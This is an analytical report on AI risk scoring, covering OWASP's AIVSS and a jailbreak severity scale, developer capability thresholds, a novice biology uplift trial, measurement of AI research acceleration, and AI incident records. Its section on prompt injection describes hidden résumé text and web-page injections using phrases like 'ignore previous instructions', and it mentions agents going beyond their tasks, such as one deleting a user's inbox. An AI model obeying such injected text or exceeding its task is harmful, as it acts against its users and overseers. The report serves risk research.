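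### What the weights decide

A flaw with the maximum CVSS score of 10.0 is rated only Medium if the agent has strong protection. No distance to 10 remains, so the agent part is zero however powerful the agent is, and the total is 10 × 0.67 = 6.7. Under deadlines like those of Determinate Systems, the team would have 45 days to fix the flaw instead of 7. No flaw in a strongly protected agent can be rated above Medium, and no flaw in a partly protected one can be rated Critical, because the highest possible scores are 6.7 and 8.3.

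Strong protection may well justify a longer deadline, and OWASP sets a demanding standard for it. Protections must be validated and consistently enforced under real conditions, and an assessor who can't show this has to use 1.00. But the designers chose the value of 0.67 through discussion, and nobody has yet measured it. OWASP calls it provisional and plans to adjust it when organisations report how well their protections work. If it were 0.70, the same flaw would score 7.0 and be rated High.

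The value for a partial factor raises the same difficulty. Suppose one agent has five factors at full strength and lacks the other five, and another has all ten partially. Both have a factor sum of 5, so with a CVSS 5.0 flaw both score 7.4. If a partial factor counted as 0.3 instead of 0.5, the second agent would score 6.5 and drop to Medium. If it counted as 0.7, the second agent would score 8.4, well above the first. The weight for Low damage in CVSS version 3.1 had the same fault.

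The sum also gives every factor the same weight. An agent might take only structured commands, log everything and have no memory, yet be able to delete a company's production database without asking anyone. It would get full marks for independence and tools and zero for everything else, so its factor sum would be 2 and a CVSS 5.0 flaw would score 6.0. The online assistant in OWASP's example has no relevant tools, but its sum of 6.5 would give the same flaw 8.2. Independence and powerful tools are dangerous mainly in combination, and a sum doesn't reflect this. That is true even if, as a defender of the method could argue, the database program is hardly an agent and its CVSS score should cover the damage.

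OWASP acknowledges part of the problem. It warns users that AIVSS scores are ordinal, tells them never to average scores, and says that a 9.4 and a 9.7 should count as equal because both are Critical. Critics of CVSS asked for this kind of warning. But the AIVSS formula multiplies a CVSS score by fractions that stand for verbal ratings. Because CVSS version 4.0 scores are ranks, the formula does the kind of arithmetic that OWASP tells users not to do with AIVSS scores. OWASP is also working on a decision-tree version, based on SSVC, to use alongside the scores.

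Once somebody has demonstrated an attack, news of real attacks barely changes an AIVSS score. OWASP's example of an attacker who takes control of an agent's tools has a CVSS score of 9.4 and a factor sum of 9, and its AIVSS score is 9.7 if nobody knows of an attack and 9.9 if attackers are using the flaw. The online assistant scores 4.7 if there is no known attack, 7.1 if somebody has demonstrated one and 7.2 if attackers are using it. OWASP argues that the gap between demonstration and attack is negligible for agents, since many attacks are written in ordinary language and attackers can use AI to build the rest. That is plausible for some attacks, but it is a claim about what attackers do, and in software only a small share of the flaws with public attack code were attacked.

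### Scoring the agent or the attack

AIVSS requires analysts to judge ten factors on top of a CVSS score, and they already disagree about CVSS. Each factor has only three grades, all with written definitions, which should help them agree. But the definitions describe the agent, for instance by whether it has a long-term memory, while the worked examples often grade how much the factor matters to a particular attack.

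In one of OWASP's examples, several agents run in parallel and a programming mistake leaves gaps in their logs. The flaw's CVSS score is 5.3. OWASP gives the agents 0 for control through natural language because the mistake is in the code, and 0 for use of their surroundings because the flaw doesn't depend on context. The factors add up to 6.5 and the final score is 8.3, or High. An assessor who followed the definitions in the same document might find that people instruct these agents in plain language and that the agents act on a wide range of information, and so give both factors 1. The sum would then be 8.5 and the final score 9.2, or Critical.

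In another example, a criminal uses a deepfake to extort a chief executive. OWASP grades the criminal's own system, including its ability to generate video. It gives the system the maximum score for opacity because the deception is hard to detect, though it defines opacity by whether people can trace the agent's decisions. The overall score is 9.3, while a compromised agent that shuts off a city's water supply scores 9.2. OWASP would tell users to treat the two as equal because both are Critical, but a city council might consider the water shutoff more serious.

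To help with disagreements like these, CVSS requires anyone who publishes a score to also publish the grades behind it. OWASP makes this optional for AIVSS. Without the ten factor scores, a reader can't tell whether a 9.2 reflects a severe flaw, a powerful agent or an assessor who read the definitions differently.

### What researchers have tested

Before either scale existed, Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks against LLMs*, applied CVSS and similar systems to 56 published attacks on language models. They had three language models score each attack and averaged the results. The scores hardly varied between attacks, and Bahar and Wazan concluded that many of the old metrics, especially those with fixed sets of answers, don't suit such attacks.

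Their study supports the case for a new scale, but it has limitations. Averaging three models' answers hides how much the models disagreed. Language models may also give similar grades to anything described to them as an attack, and the researchers had no record of harm to show whether the 56 attacks actually differed in severity. AIVSS may not fix the lack of variation either. Its ten worked examples range from 2.1 to 9.4 under CVSS, but only from 7.1 to 10.0 under AIVSS. Seven are Critical under AIVSS, compared with three under CVSS. OWASP chose the examples to illustrate serious risks, so high scores are expected, but the formula did narrow the differences between them.

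The examples for AIVSS and CJS come from their designers, so they can't show whether outsiders would reach the same ratings. Researchers could check this fairly easily by giving the same twenty jailbreaks to a group of assessors, and to the same people again nine months later, as Wunder and colleagues did with CVSS. Testing the ratings against real attacks would be harder, because it requires a record of which jailbreaks criminals have used.

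Such a record is a long way off because much of the evidence is private. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete ways to report a jailbreak, and that most of these require the finder to keep the jailbreak secret. Barton-Cooper works at MATS, which supports AI safety research, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers. A jailbreak will also go unrated if the company doesn't read the report. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of harmful requests, including some about chemical weapons, and received only an automated reply.

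### Who should own the scale

Everyone in this debate wants some shared vocabulary. Resilient Cyber points out that jailbreaks are a permanent feature of AI models, citing a proof by the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of safeguards can stop every one. Companies will therefore have to decide which to fix first, as they do with software flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that one developer's most severe finding might barely interest another, as happened with software flaws before CVSS.

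The newsletter Resilient Cyber mainly objects that CJS leaves out where the model is running. The same jailbreak matters far more in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. The newsletter expects that most organisations won't add this information themselves, because they didn't with CVSS.

This objection is stronger for some jailbreaks than for others. CJS is mainly about attackers who use a model as a tool against somebody else, and it makes little difference to the victim whether that model was also answering customers' questions. Who can access the model does matter, because a jailbreak is less useful to criminals if only a few vetted companies have the model it works on, and no CJS axis covers that directly. When the attacker's target is the organisation running the model, deployment matters a great deal, and AIVSS is the better fit because its factors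 describe what the agent can do. A company might need both ratings, and they could differ widely for the same jailbreak.

CNAS proposed four axes of its own while Fable 5 was still offline: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Universality, unlocks and diffusion roughly match breadth, capability gain and discoverability in CJS. Depth is new, and measures whether a jailbreak lasts for one reply, a conversation or a long task that an agent carries out alone. A technique that works for one reply may be useless for an attack with thirty steps. CNAS doesn't add its axes together, and leaves officials to match their response to the assessment, from a simple fix to cutting off public access.

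The critics also object that companies would be rating jailbreaks of their own models. Developers like to announce that their models have withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to grade a successful jailbreak low. The CJS floor prevents a company from lowering the total afterwards, but not from giving low scores on the axes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support CJS and want other developers to join in. They also ask for published rubrics and appeals to an independent expert. If a company overrides the expert, they think its leaders should have to approve the decision and it should appear in published statistics, so that a habit of grading low would be visible.

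Resilient Cyber, whose author discloses being a founding member of AIVSS, would prefer to move the scale to a body such as OWASP. The other founding members of AIVSS include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA. The move would therefore change who runs the process more than who takes part, though it would give outsiders a vote that they don't have on a company's draft.

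An independent assessor isn't necessarily better, as CISA's first score for the curl flaw showed. An outside body rating jailbreaks would also know less than the developer unless it could test them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC that would take in reports, bring in specialists to check the results and notify every affected company at once. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on models from across the industry. Running the same jailbreak and the same tasks on a dozen models would replace much of the guesswork about breadth and capability gain with measurements. Such tests would also have let officials check Anthropic's claim that weaker models could do the same before deciding whether to restrict Fable 5.

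## Do AI capability levels predict harm?

CJS and AIVSS rate one jailbreak or one flaw at a time, while a capability level rates a whole model's ability in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking. Every level depends on a forecast that, without extra safeguards, a model this capable would make serious harm more likely. Security teams made a similar assumption when they fixed flaws scored 9.8 before those scored 5.3, and researchers could use records of attacks to test how well the scores predicted them. Capability levels have no such record, because the harms they concern, such as an epidemic started with an AI model's help, haven't happened. Researchers can check narrower questions, such as whether a model that does well on tests helps people do dangerous work, and whether developers assign the levels correctly.

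### How a test result becomes a safeguard

METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the safety policies of 12 companies that build such models. Most of these companies have set capability thresholds.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with Critical capability could open new routes. Under the framework, OpenAI can't release a High model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards to use.

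In August 2026, OpenAI applied its Preparedness Framework to an unreleased model called Astra. Internal tests showed large advances in programming and hacking. After combining the results with experts' assessments, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity, and announced this on August 7 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). If Astra is Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to have safeguards on its own development work. But OpenAI hadn't yet specified those safeguards when the current framework came out in 2025, according to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

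OpenAI announced only that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the level, which is a weaker claim than saying it had. Tests often can't support a stronger claim. METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Once a model solves most of the tasks in a test, the result shows only a minimum level of ability, and people have to judge how much higher it might be.

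Google DeepMind's tests are meant to give early warning that a model is nearing a Critical Capability Level, at which it could cause severe harm without added safeguards. Staff then analyse the model's abilities more fully and decide explicitly whether the risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026, the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some fields.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four thresholds. One covers AI that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and another covers AI that could replace the rare experts needed to design new kinds. The other two cover AI systems that could sabotage important work and AI that automates research. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it can't yet specify in detail which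 tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

In the earlier version of this policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if a model was about to reach the next level before the required safeguards were ready, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped that promise in February 2026. An executive's reasoning, according to Semafor, was that one company shouldn't bind itself while its competitors race ahead.

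### What a level leaves out

Capability levels are ordinal. Critical is worse than High, but the definitions don't specify how much worse, and a High in biology isn't the same amount of danger as a High in hacking. Averaging a model's levels therefore makes no sense. Few people try, since each model has only two or three levels and they are given as words.

A capability level, like a CVSS base score, describes the system itself and leaves out its surroundings. Two models that are equally good at designing attacks on power stations have the same level, even if anybody can download the first and strip out its safeguards while only fifty vetted companies can use the second. The level also leaves out whether anybody wants to attack a power station and how well power stations are defended. Anthropic's sabotage threshold, for instance, covers systems that could plausibly do great damage "if directed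 toward this goal", regardless of how likely that is.

The companies do consider these factors after assigning a capability level. OpenAI estimates the likelihood of severe harm with its safeguards in place, and Anthropic publishes reports that rate the risk remaining after its own. These assessments resemble the environmental metrics in CVSS, which hardly anybody fills in. An AI developer is better placed to make such an assessment because it runs the safeguards itself.

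A capability level can still get risk wrong. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security staff, states that Anthropic's second risk report raised two of its four risk ratings, though neither went above "low". One was for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic had discovered a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. The gap did not change what the models could do, so a capability level would have stayed the same throughout.

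### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Anthropic's first biological threshold concerns help given to people who have basic training, and that part can be tested with human participants. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

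The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught the participants any techniques or told them which materials to use. The judges didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus:

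| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters, core tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Researchers' assumption when planning, core tasks | 40.4% | 18.8% |

The difference in the main outcome was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference for any single task. The forecasters had expected AI to more than double the completion rate.

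Tests of the same models had suggested the opposite. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about laboratory problems. Its developers reported that OpenAI's o3, which participants in the trial could use, scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. But a beginner may not know what to ask, or notice a wrong answer as a virologist might. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and materials. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching somebody do it.

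The trial bears directly on Anthropic's level for Claude Opus 4, which the company released in May 2025 with stronger safeguards against biological misuse because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold. One group in the trial had access to that model without the classifiers, and the group as a whole did no better on the main outcome. That is some evidence of a false alarm, but it isn't strong. So few people in either group finished that the researchers calculated the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

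There were also signs of a smaller effect. Participants with AI grew their cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of them got through 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, for a weapon that could kill millions, a 40% rise in the number of beginners who succeed could matter a great deal.

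The trial tested beginners, so it can't show how much AI helps trained biologists, who could recognise a bad answer and might gain more. It also left out much of what an attacker would have to do, such as getting the materials and joining the steps into one project. The models it tested were from mid-2025 and are far weaker than those of late 2026. A developer can't use the result to show that a current model is below the threshold. The trial does show that a model can beat experts on a written test and still give beginners little measurable help at the bench, so the test score alone is poor evidence that the harm is near.

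### Hacking tests and real attacks

Test results carry over to real systems more directly in cybersecurity. The novices had to carry out a model's advice themselves, but a model that breaks into a practice server can send the same commands to a real one. Anthropic's Mythos, for instance, can find exploitable flaws in working software as well as in exercises.

The next step, from a possible attack to an actual one, is less certain, but software security has long records on it. A model's success in a hacking test is much the same kind of evidence as published attack code, because both show that someone could carry out an attack. The studies of CVSS found that attackers were more likely to use a flaw if attack code for it was public, but they still did not use most such flaws.

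Those records come from years when a skilled person had to spend time writing each attack. If a model can write a working attack for almost any flaw within hours, attackers may use many flaws they would once have ignored, which would make the old rates too low. But something else, such as the difficulty of finding victims who will pay, might still limit attacks. Comparing attacks before and after the release of a strong hacking model could help show which is happening, although other changes in the same months would blur the result.

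OpenAI and Anthropic disagree on whether hacking belongs among the levels. OpenAI has a High and a Critical level for it. Anthropic's policy has no cybersecurity threshold, so an Anthropic model with exactly Astra's abilities would not cross one, though Anthropic did restrict Fable 5's hacking abilities. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Zvi Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks alone aren't catastrophic enough but finds the omission odd.

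### Has AI doubled the pace of AI research?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research matters because faster AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner. The company counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate and automation plausibly explains much of the increase.

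In Anthropic's example of doubling, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, which together make a factor of 9. A year at double the rate brings two years' progress, a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. The new rate has to be double both the rate the company would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it had sustained without that help over at least three generations of models.

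In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It gave a central estimate of just below 2 times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

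Readers of the public report would have learned only that the figure was under 2, not that it was 1.97. CVSS users lose information in the same way when they see that a flaw is rated High but not that it scored 8.9.

METR published a second study on the same day, November 5. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of its team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. They thought AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October 2026, with substantial uncertainty.

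Part of the uncertainty comes from the scale. METR relied partly on an index that combines the results of many tests into one number, and its main analysis of the index gave a speed-up of 1.9. But converting the share of tasks a model solves into a measure of ability requires an assumption about how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed. Other assumptions gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. A claim that progress has doubled needs a scale on which equal steps mean equal progress, and here the size of the steps depends on a choice that the data don't determine. The weight for Low damage in the CVSS formula had the same weakness.

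Staff impressions don't settle it either. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how that could fit with the rate of progress only doubling. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power, so if computing power keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of the improvement in algorithms, or four to nine times. Cotra thinks the required speedup may now be nearer ten times, because the easiest improvements have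 already been found. This all depends on a very simple model, but it explains why Anthropic's policy distinguishes doubling the rate of progress from doubling researchers' productivity.

### A threshold that a forecast can trigger

In early November, Anthropic said in documents for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra argued on November 6 that it had already met it. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, but based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

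Anthropic and its critics can therefore agree that the threshold is met and still disagree about whether the acceleration has happened, because under the wording "observe or expect" a forecast is enough. Allowing forecasts is sensible for a danger that could grow quickly, since a company that waited for proof might get it too late to prepare.

The forecast in Anthropic's rule is too vague to check, because it sets no date by which the expected doubling must arrive and no minimum probability. If progress is no faster a year from now, the company could reasonably say that it had expected the change later. An EPSS forecast covers 30 days, after which anyone with the attack records can see how well it did. Anthropic could make its own forecast checkable by publishing a figure, such as a 70% chance of a doubling by the following June, and reporting afterwards whether the doubling happened.

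### Developers rating themselves

All three companies decide for themselves which level a model has reached. The main criticism in the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* is that Google DeepMind's policy relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability. An AI developer has even more reason than a software vendor to choose a low rating, because a higher one can require new safeguards for its most valuable product.

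The record so far doesn't show that AI companies consistently choose low ratings. OpenAI publicly reported its doubts about Astra within a day of reaching them. Anthropic said in August that it hadn't crossed its research threshold, though METR thought it plausibly had. By November 10, Anthropic had declared the threshold met, without claiming to have observed the doubling. The type of document may have influenced what the companies said, since a lower figure in a public safety report reassures people, while omitting a known risk from an investor filing can lead to lawsuits.

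Outside reviewers have helped, within limits that the companies set. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's first risk report in May and thought it didn't adequately support its conclusion on automated research. METR's objections included a staff survey's small sample and poorly framed questions. METR's (2026) September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which could edit the text before METR signed off on it. Anthropic could also veto publication of an October review of the sabotage section, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but Anthropic made no redactions.

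In November, METR had far more access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic argued that the details could help other developers speed up. That is a fair reason if the danger in question is faster AI research, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's business. METR was free to state its conclusions and to report that there were redactions. However, nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check the reasoning, as they could with a CVSS score by recalculating it from its published grades.

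Outsiders would struggle even without redactions, because the company hasn't released the most informative models. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A reader who saw only the public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate.

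### When a false alarm is worth the price

A developer can reply that it assigns levels to have safeguards ready before anybody gets hurt, and that it must accept some false alarms to avoid acting too late. On this view, if the models of mid-2025 gave novices little help, Anthropic lost something by applying stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, but far less than it might have lost by doing nothing.

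The argument depends on costs. For example, suppose a catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage and a safeguard would halve its probability. The safeguard pays for itself if it costs less than $50 billion times the probability of the catastrophe without it.

| Precaution | Assumed cost | Worth it if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | $50 million | 0.1% |
| Blocking some useful answers | $1 billion | 2% |
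| No sales for three months | $17 billion | 34% |

The last cost is Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026, which Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The other figures are invented. Cheap monitoring would break even if 999 of every 1,000 alarms were false. Stopping sales would need a much better predictor, unless the possible damage were far greater. If the damage were $10 trillion, stopping sales would be worth it when more than 0.34% of alarms were true.

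So the defence is strong for precautions that take little effort and guard against very large harms, provided they work. Many of Anthropic's plans for the research threshold fit that description, including keeping and analysing logs of all critical AI development work, testing its models' behaviour more thoroughly and publishing risk reports with outside review. A false alarm does little harm if a careful company might take the same precautions anyway. But mild precautions may also prevent less harm, and then assuming that they halve the risk overestimates their benefit.

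The case for precaution is weaker when precautions cause harm of their own. A classifier that blocks hacking requests also blocks people who defend networks, as users found when Fable 5 returned with a wider safety margin. Anthropic similarly argues that if it paused while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Companies have an interest in believing this, but if it is true, a false alarm that led to a pause would do harm beyond lost sales.

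A threshold is also less useful for setting priorities when nearly everything crosses it. The payment-card industry's severity threshold of 4.0, for example, flags nearly every software vulnerability. Similarly, if every new leading model reaches High in biology, that level will still trigger safeguards, but it won't help anyone decide which model needs the most attention.

If a developer guards a model closely and nobody uses it to make a weapon, it is also hard to tell whether the safeguards stopped an attack or there was none to stop. Trials like the one by Hong and colleagues are therefore valuable, because they test models with the classifiers off on harmless tasks. Repeating them with current models and more participants would show whether the warnings are becoming more accurate.

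If METR is right about July's models, Anthropic still erred in August by reporting a threshold as uncrossed when it may have been crossed. A company that accepts false alarms for the sake of safety should have treated an estimate of 1.97 as a 2, because the margin of error was much wider than 0.03.

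## Could the likelihood of AI harm be estimated from observed incidents?

EPSS forecasts attacks on software flaws by learning from records of earlier attacks. If similar records existed for AI, developers could check whether the models they rate as dangerous are the ones that cause harm.

### What EPSS had to learn from

By June 2026, EPSS scored more than 318,000 CVEs, according to Empirical Security, and every company uses the same score for the same flaw. Attacks on these flaws are common. For version 3, Jacobs and colleagues collected 6.4 million observations, or about 2,700 a day, each of an attempt to exploit a particular CVE on a particular day. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reported that around 12,000 vulnerabilities were exploited each month.

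The builders can also check each forecast after 30 days, using private sensor data that security companies share with them. Some AI harms nearly meet these conditions, while others meet none of them.

### Counting prompt injections

In a prompt injection, somebody hides text in material that an AI model will read, such as a web page, to make the model do something its user didn't ask for. These attempts are frequent enough for researchers to count them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés collected by the recruitment company hireEZ. About 1% contained text that screening software could read but people couldn't see, such as white letters on a white page.

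More than 90% of the hidden passages contained no instructions and only added skills or experience. Counting these as attacks raises the rate about tenfold. The researchers didn't measure whether the hidden text got anyone an interview.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". With two further sources, they confirmed 15,387 injections, 95% of which came from 54 templates. They then tested the injections in 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised affected pages. Smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page's structure was preserved.

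EPSS also counts attempts that fail, so a similar model could forecast which injection templates will spread to new websites in the next 30 days. It would have only a few hundred templates to learn from, and a search for known phrases misses new wordings, much as a signature misses an unknown attack. The forecast would also reveal little about harm. Around 7,000 of the injections tried to protect a site's content or identify AI bots, while about 1,500 tried to manipulate somebody's reputation. Estimating harm would require knowing how often real assistants followed the injected instructions, which only the companies that run the assistants can look up in their logs.

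### Stray agents and criminal users

Incidents in which agents go beyond their task are harder to count. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that investigators need logs of the agent's activity, details of the system and information about its tools. Public databases contain none of these, but developers and the firms that use agents can collect them.

Estimating likelihood also requires a count of the times nothing went wrong. Forty incidents in a million tasks is a thousand times the rate of forty in a billion, and outsiders seldom know how many tasks agents carried out. Companies would also have to agree on what counts as an incident. One might record an agent that worked around a broken login as a success, and another as an intrusion.

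There are few published cases of criminal misuse. OWASP's survey for the first quarter of 2026 covered eight incidents, according to Claw Times' *OWASP GenAI Exploit Roundup Q1 2026*. In one, attackers used Claude and other AI tools against Mexican government agencies and exposed about 150 gigabytes of tax and voter data. In another, an agent deleted the contents of a user's inbox. A list like this shows that such incidents can happen, but not how often they do.

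Developers' misuse reports cover cases that the developers caught and chose to publish. They miss attackers nobody caught and people who run a downloaded model on their own computers, where the developer has no logs. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts who worried that developers publicise their successes and not their failures.

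It is also hard to tell how much AI contributed. Software vulnerability databases typically don't record whether an attacker used AI, even when other sources confirm it. As attackers come to use AI routinely, researchers will lose the chance to observe what the same attackers can achieve without it.

### What reaches a public database

The best-known public collections of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Both draw mainly on news and trade media, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), although the founder of the AI Incident Database modeled it on aviation's reporting system. AIAAIC held 1,009 incidents in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that only seven submitters had supplied more than 70% of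 the incidents in the AI Incident Database.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between a harm and a database entry. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

If an incident had a 50% chance of passing each of six filters, 1.6% of incidents would reach the database. If that chance rose to 80%, 26% would, and the database would show about 17 times as many incidents even if the amount of harm hadn't changed.

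The filters also let through more incidents involving some companies and victims than others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, notes that databases built from media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any listed company it studied except Alphabet. OpenAI might cause more harm than a smaller developer, have more users or attract more journalists, and an incident count can't distinguish between these explanations.

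### A catalog of confirmed exploitation

The KEV catalog contains a few flaws in AI tools, since these tools are software and their flaws can have CVE numbers. *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story*, based on the security company Expel's monitoring of 50 AI tool vendors, found that attackers had exploited only a small percentage of such CVEs. This evidence covers the software around a model, but not jailbreaks that criminals are using against the model itself.

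A catalog of exploited jailbreaks would first need a way to identify them. A CVE refers to a mistake in particular versions of a product, but a jailbreak may work on several companies' models, still work when reworded, and stop working after an unannounced update. Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, proposed a standard machine-readable description for AI security incidents that could be linked to existing databases. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* argues that AI systems still need their own catalog and identification system. It also notes that the US government's AI Action Plan recommends a center for sharing information about AI threats.

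Such a centre would depend on companies having records to share. Piao, Woods and Li (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no policy for receiving vulnerability reports and only 18% mentioned AI risks. The EU's AI Act may produce better records, since it requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents.

### Thirty models without a catastrophe

For the worst harms, the only record is that they haven't happened. Statisticians can still get something out of a clean record. Suppose developers have released 30 powerful models and none has caused a catastrophe. If each had a probability p of causing one, the chance of a clean record would be (1 − p)³⁰. Values of p that would make the record less than 5% likely are hard to believe, so the upper bound is the value that makes it exactly 5% likely:

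(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in this formula, known as the rule of three, comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 30 models, the bound is 3/30, or about 10% per model. The same record is also consistent with a true risk of one in a million.

A bound of 10% per model still allows a 65% chance of at least one catastrophe among the next ten models. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, developers would have to release 30,000 models without a catastrophe.

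Choosing a smaller unit doesn't help. Counting each day of use by each person as a trial gives billions of trials and a tiny upper bound on the risk of each, but there will be billions of such days in the future too. Whatever the unit, a record with no catastrophes can't rule out an average of about three over a future period with as much use as the past one.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and have the same risk, and neither is true of AI models. Developers build on their earlier models and copy one another's methods, so many models may share a weakness. If the 30 models amounted to only five independent trials, the bound would be 45%. Newer models are also more capable. If only the latest three could have helped cause a catastrophe, the other 27 are no evidence of safety, and the bound is 63%. Some harms also take time. A terrorist group might need years to develop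 a biological weapon, so a model released last spring could still contribute to one.

### Chaining the steps of an attack

Engineers in other industries also struggle to estimate the likelihood of rare failures from observed incidents. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a US aviation standard under which a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. By the rule of three, confirming this with 95% confidence from experience alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years. Engineers instead work out the ways an aircraft could fail, estimate how often each part fails and combine the rates.

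SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, has tried this for cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models, each for one kind of attack, such as phishing or ransomware against a small firm. Each model estimates a year's damage:

Damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

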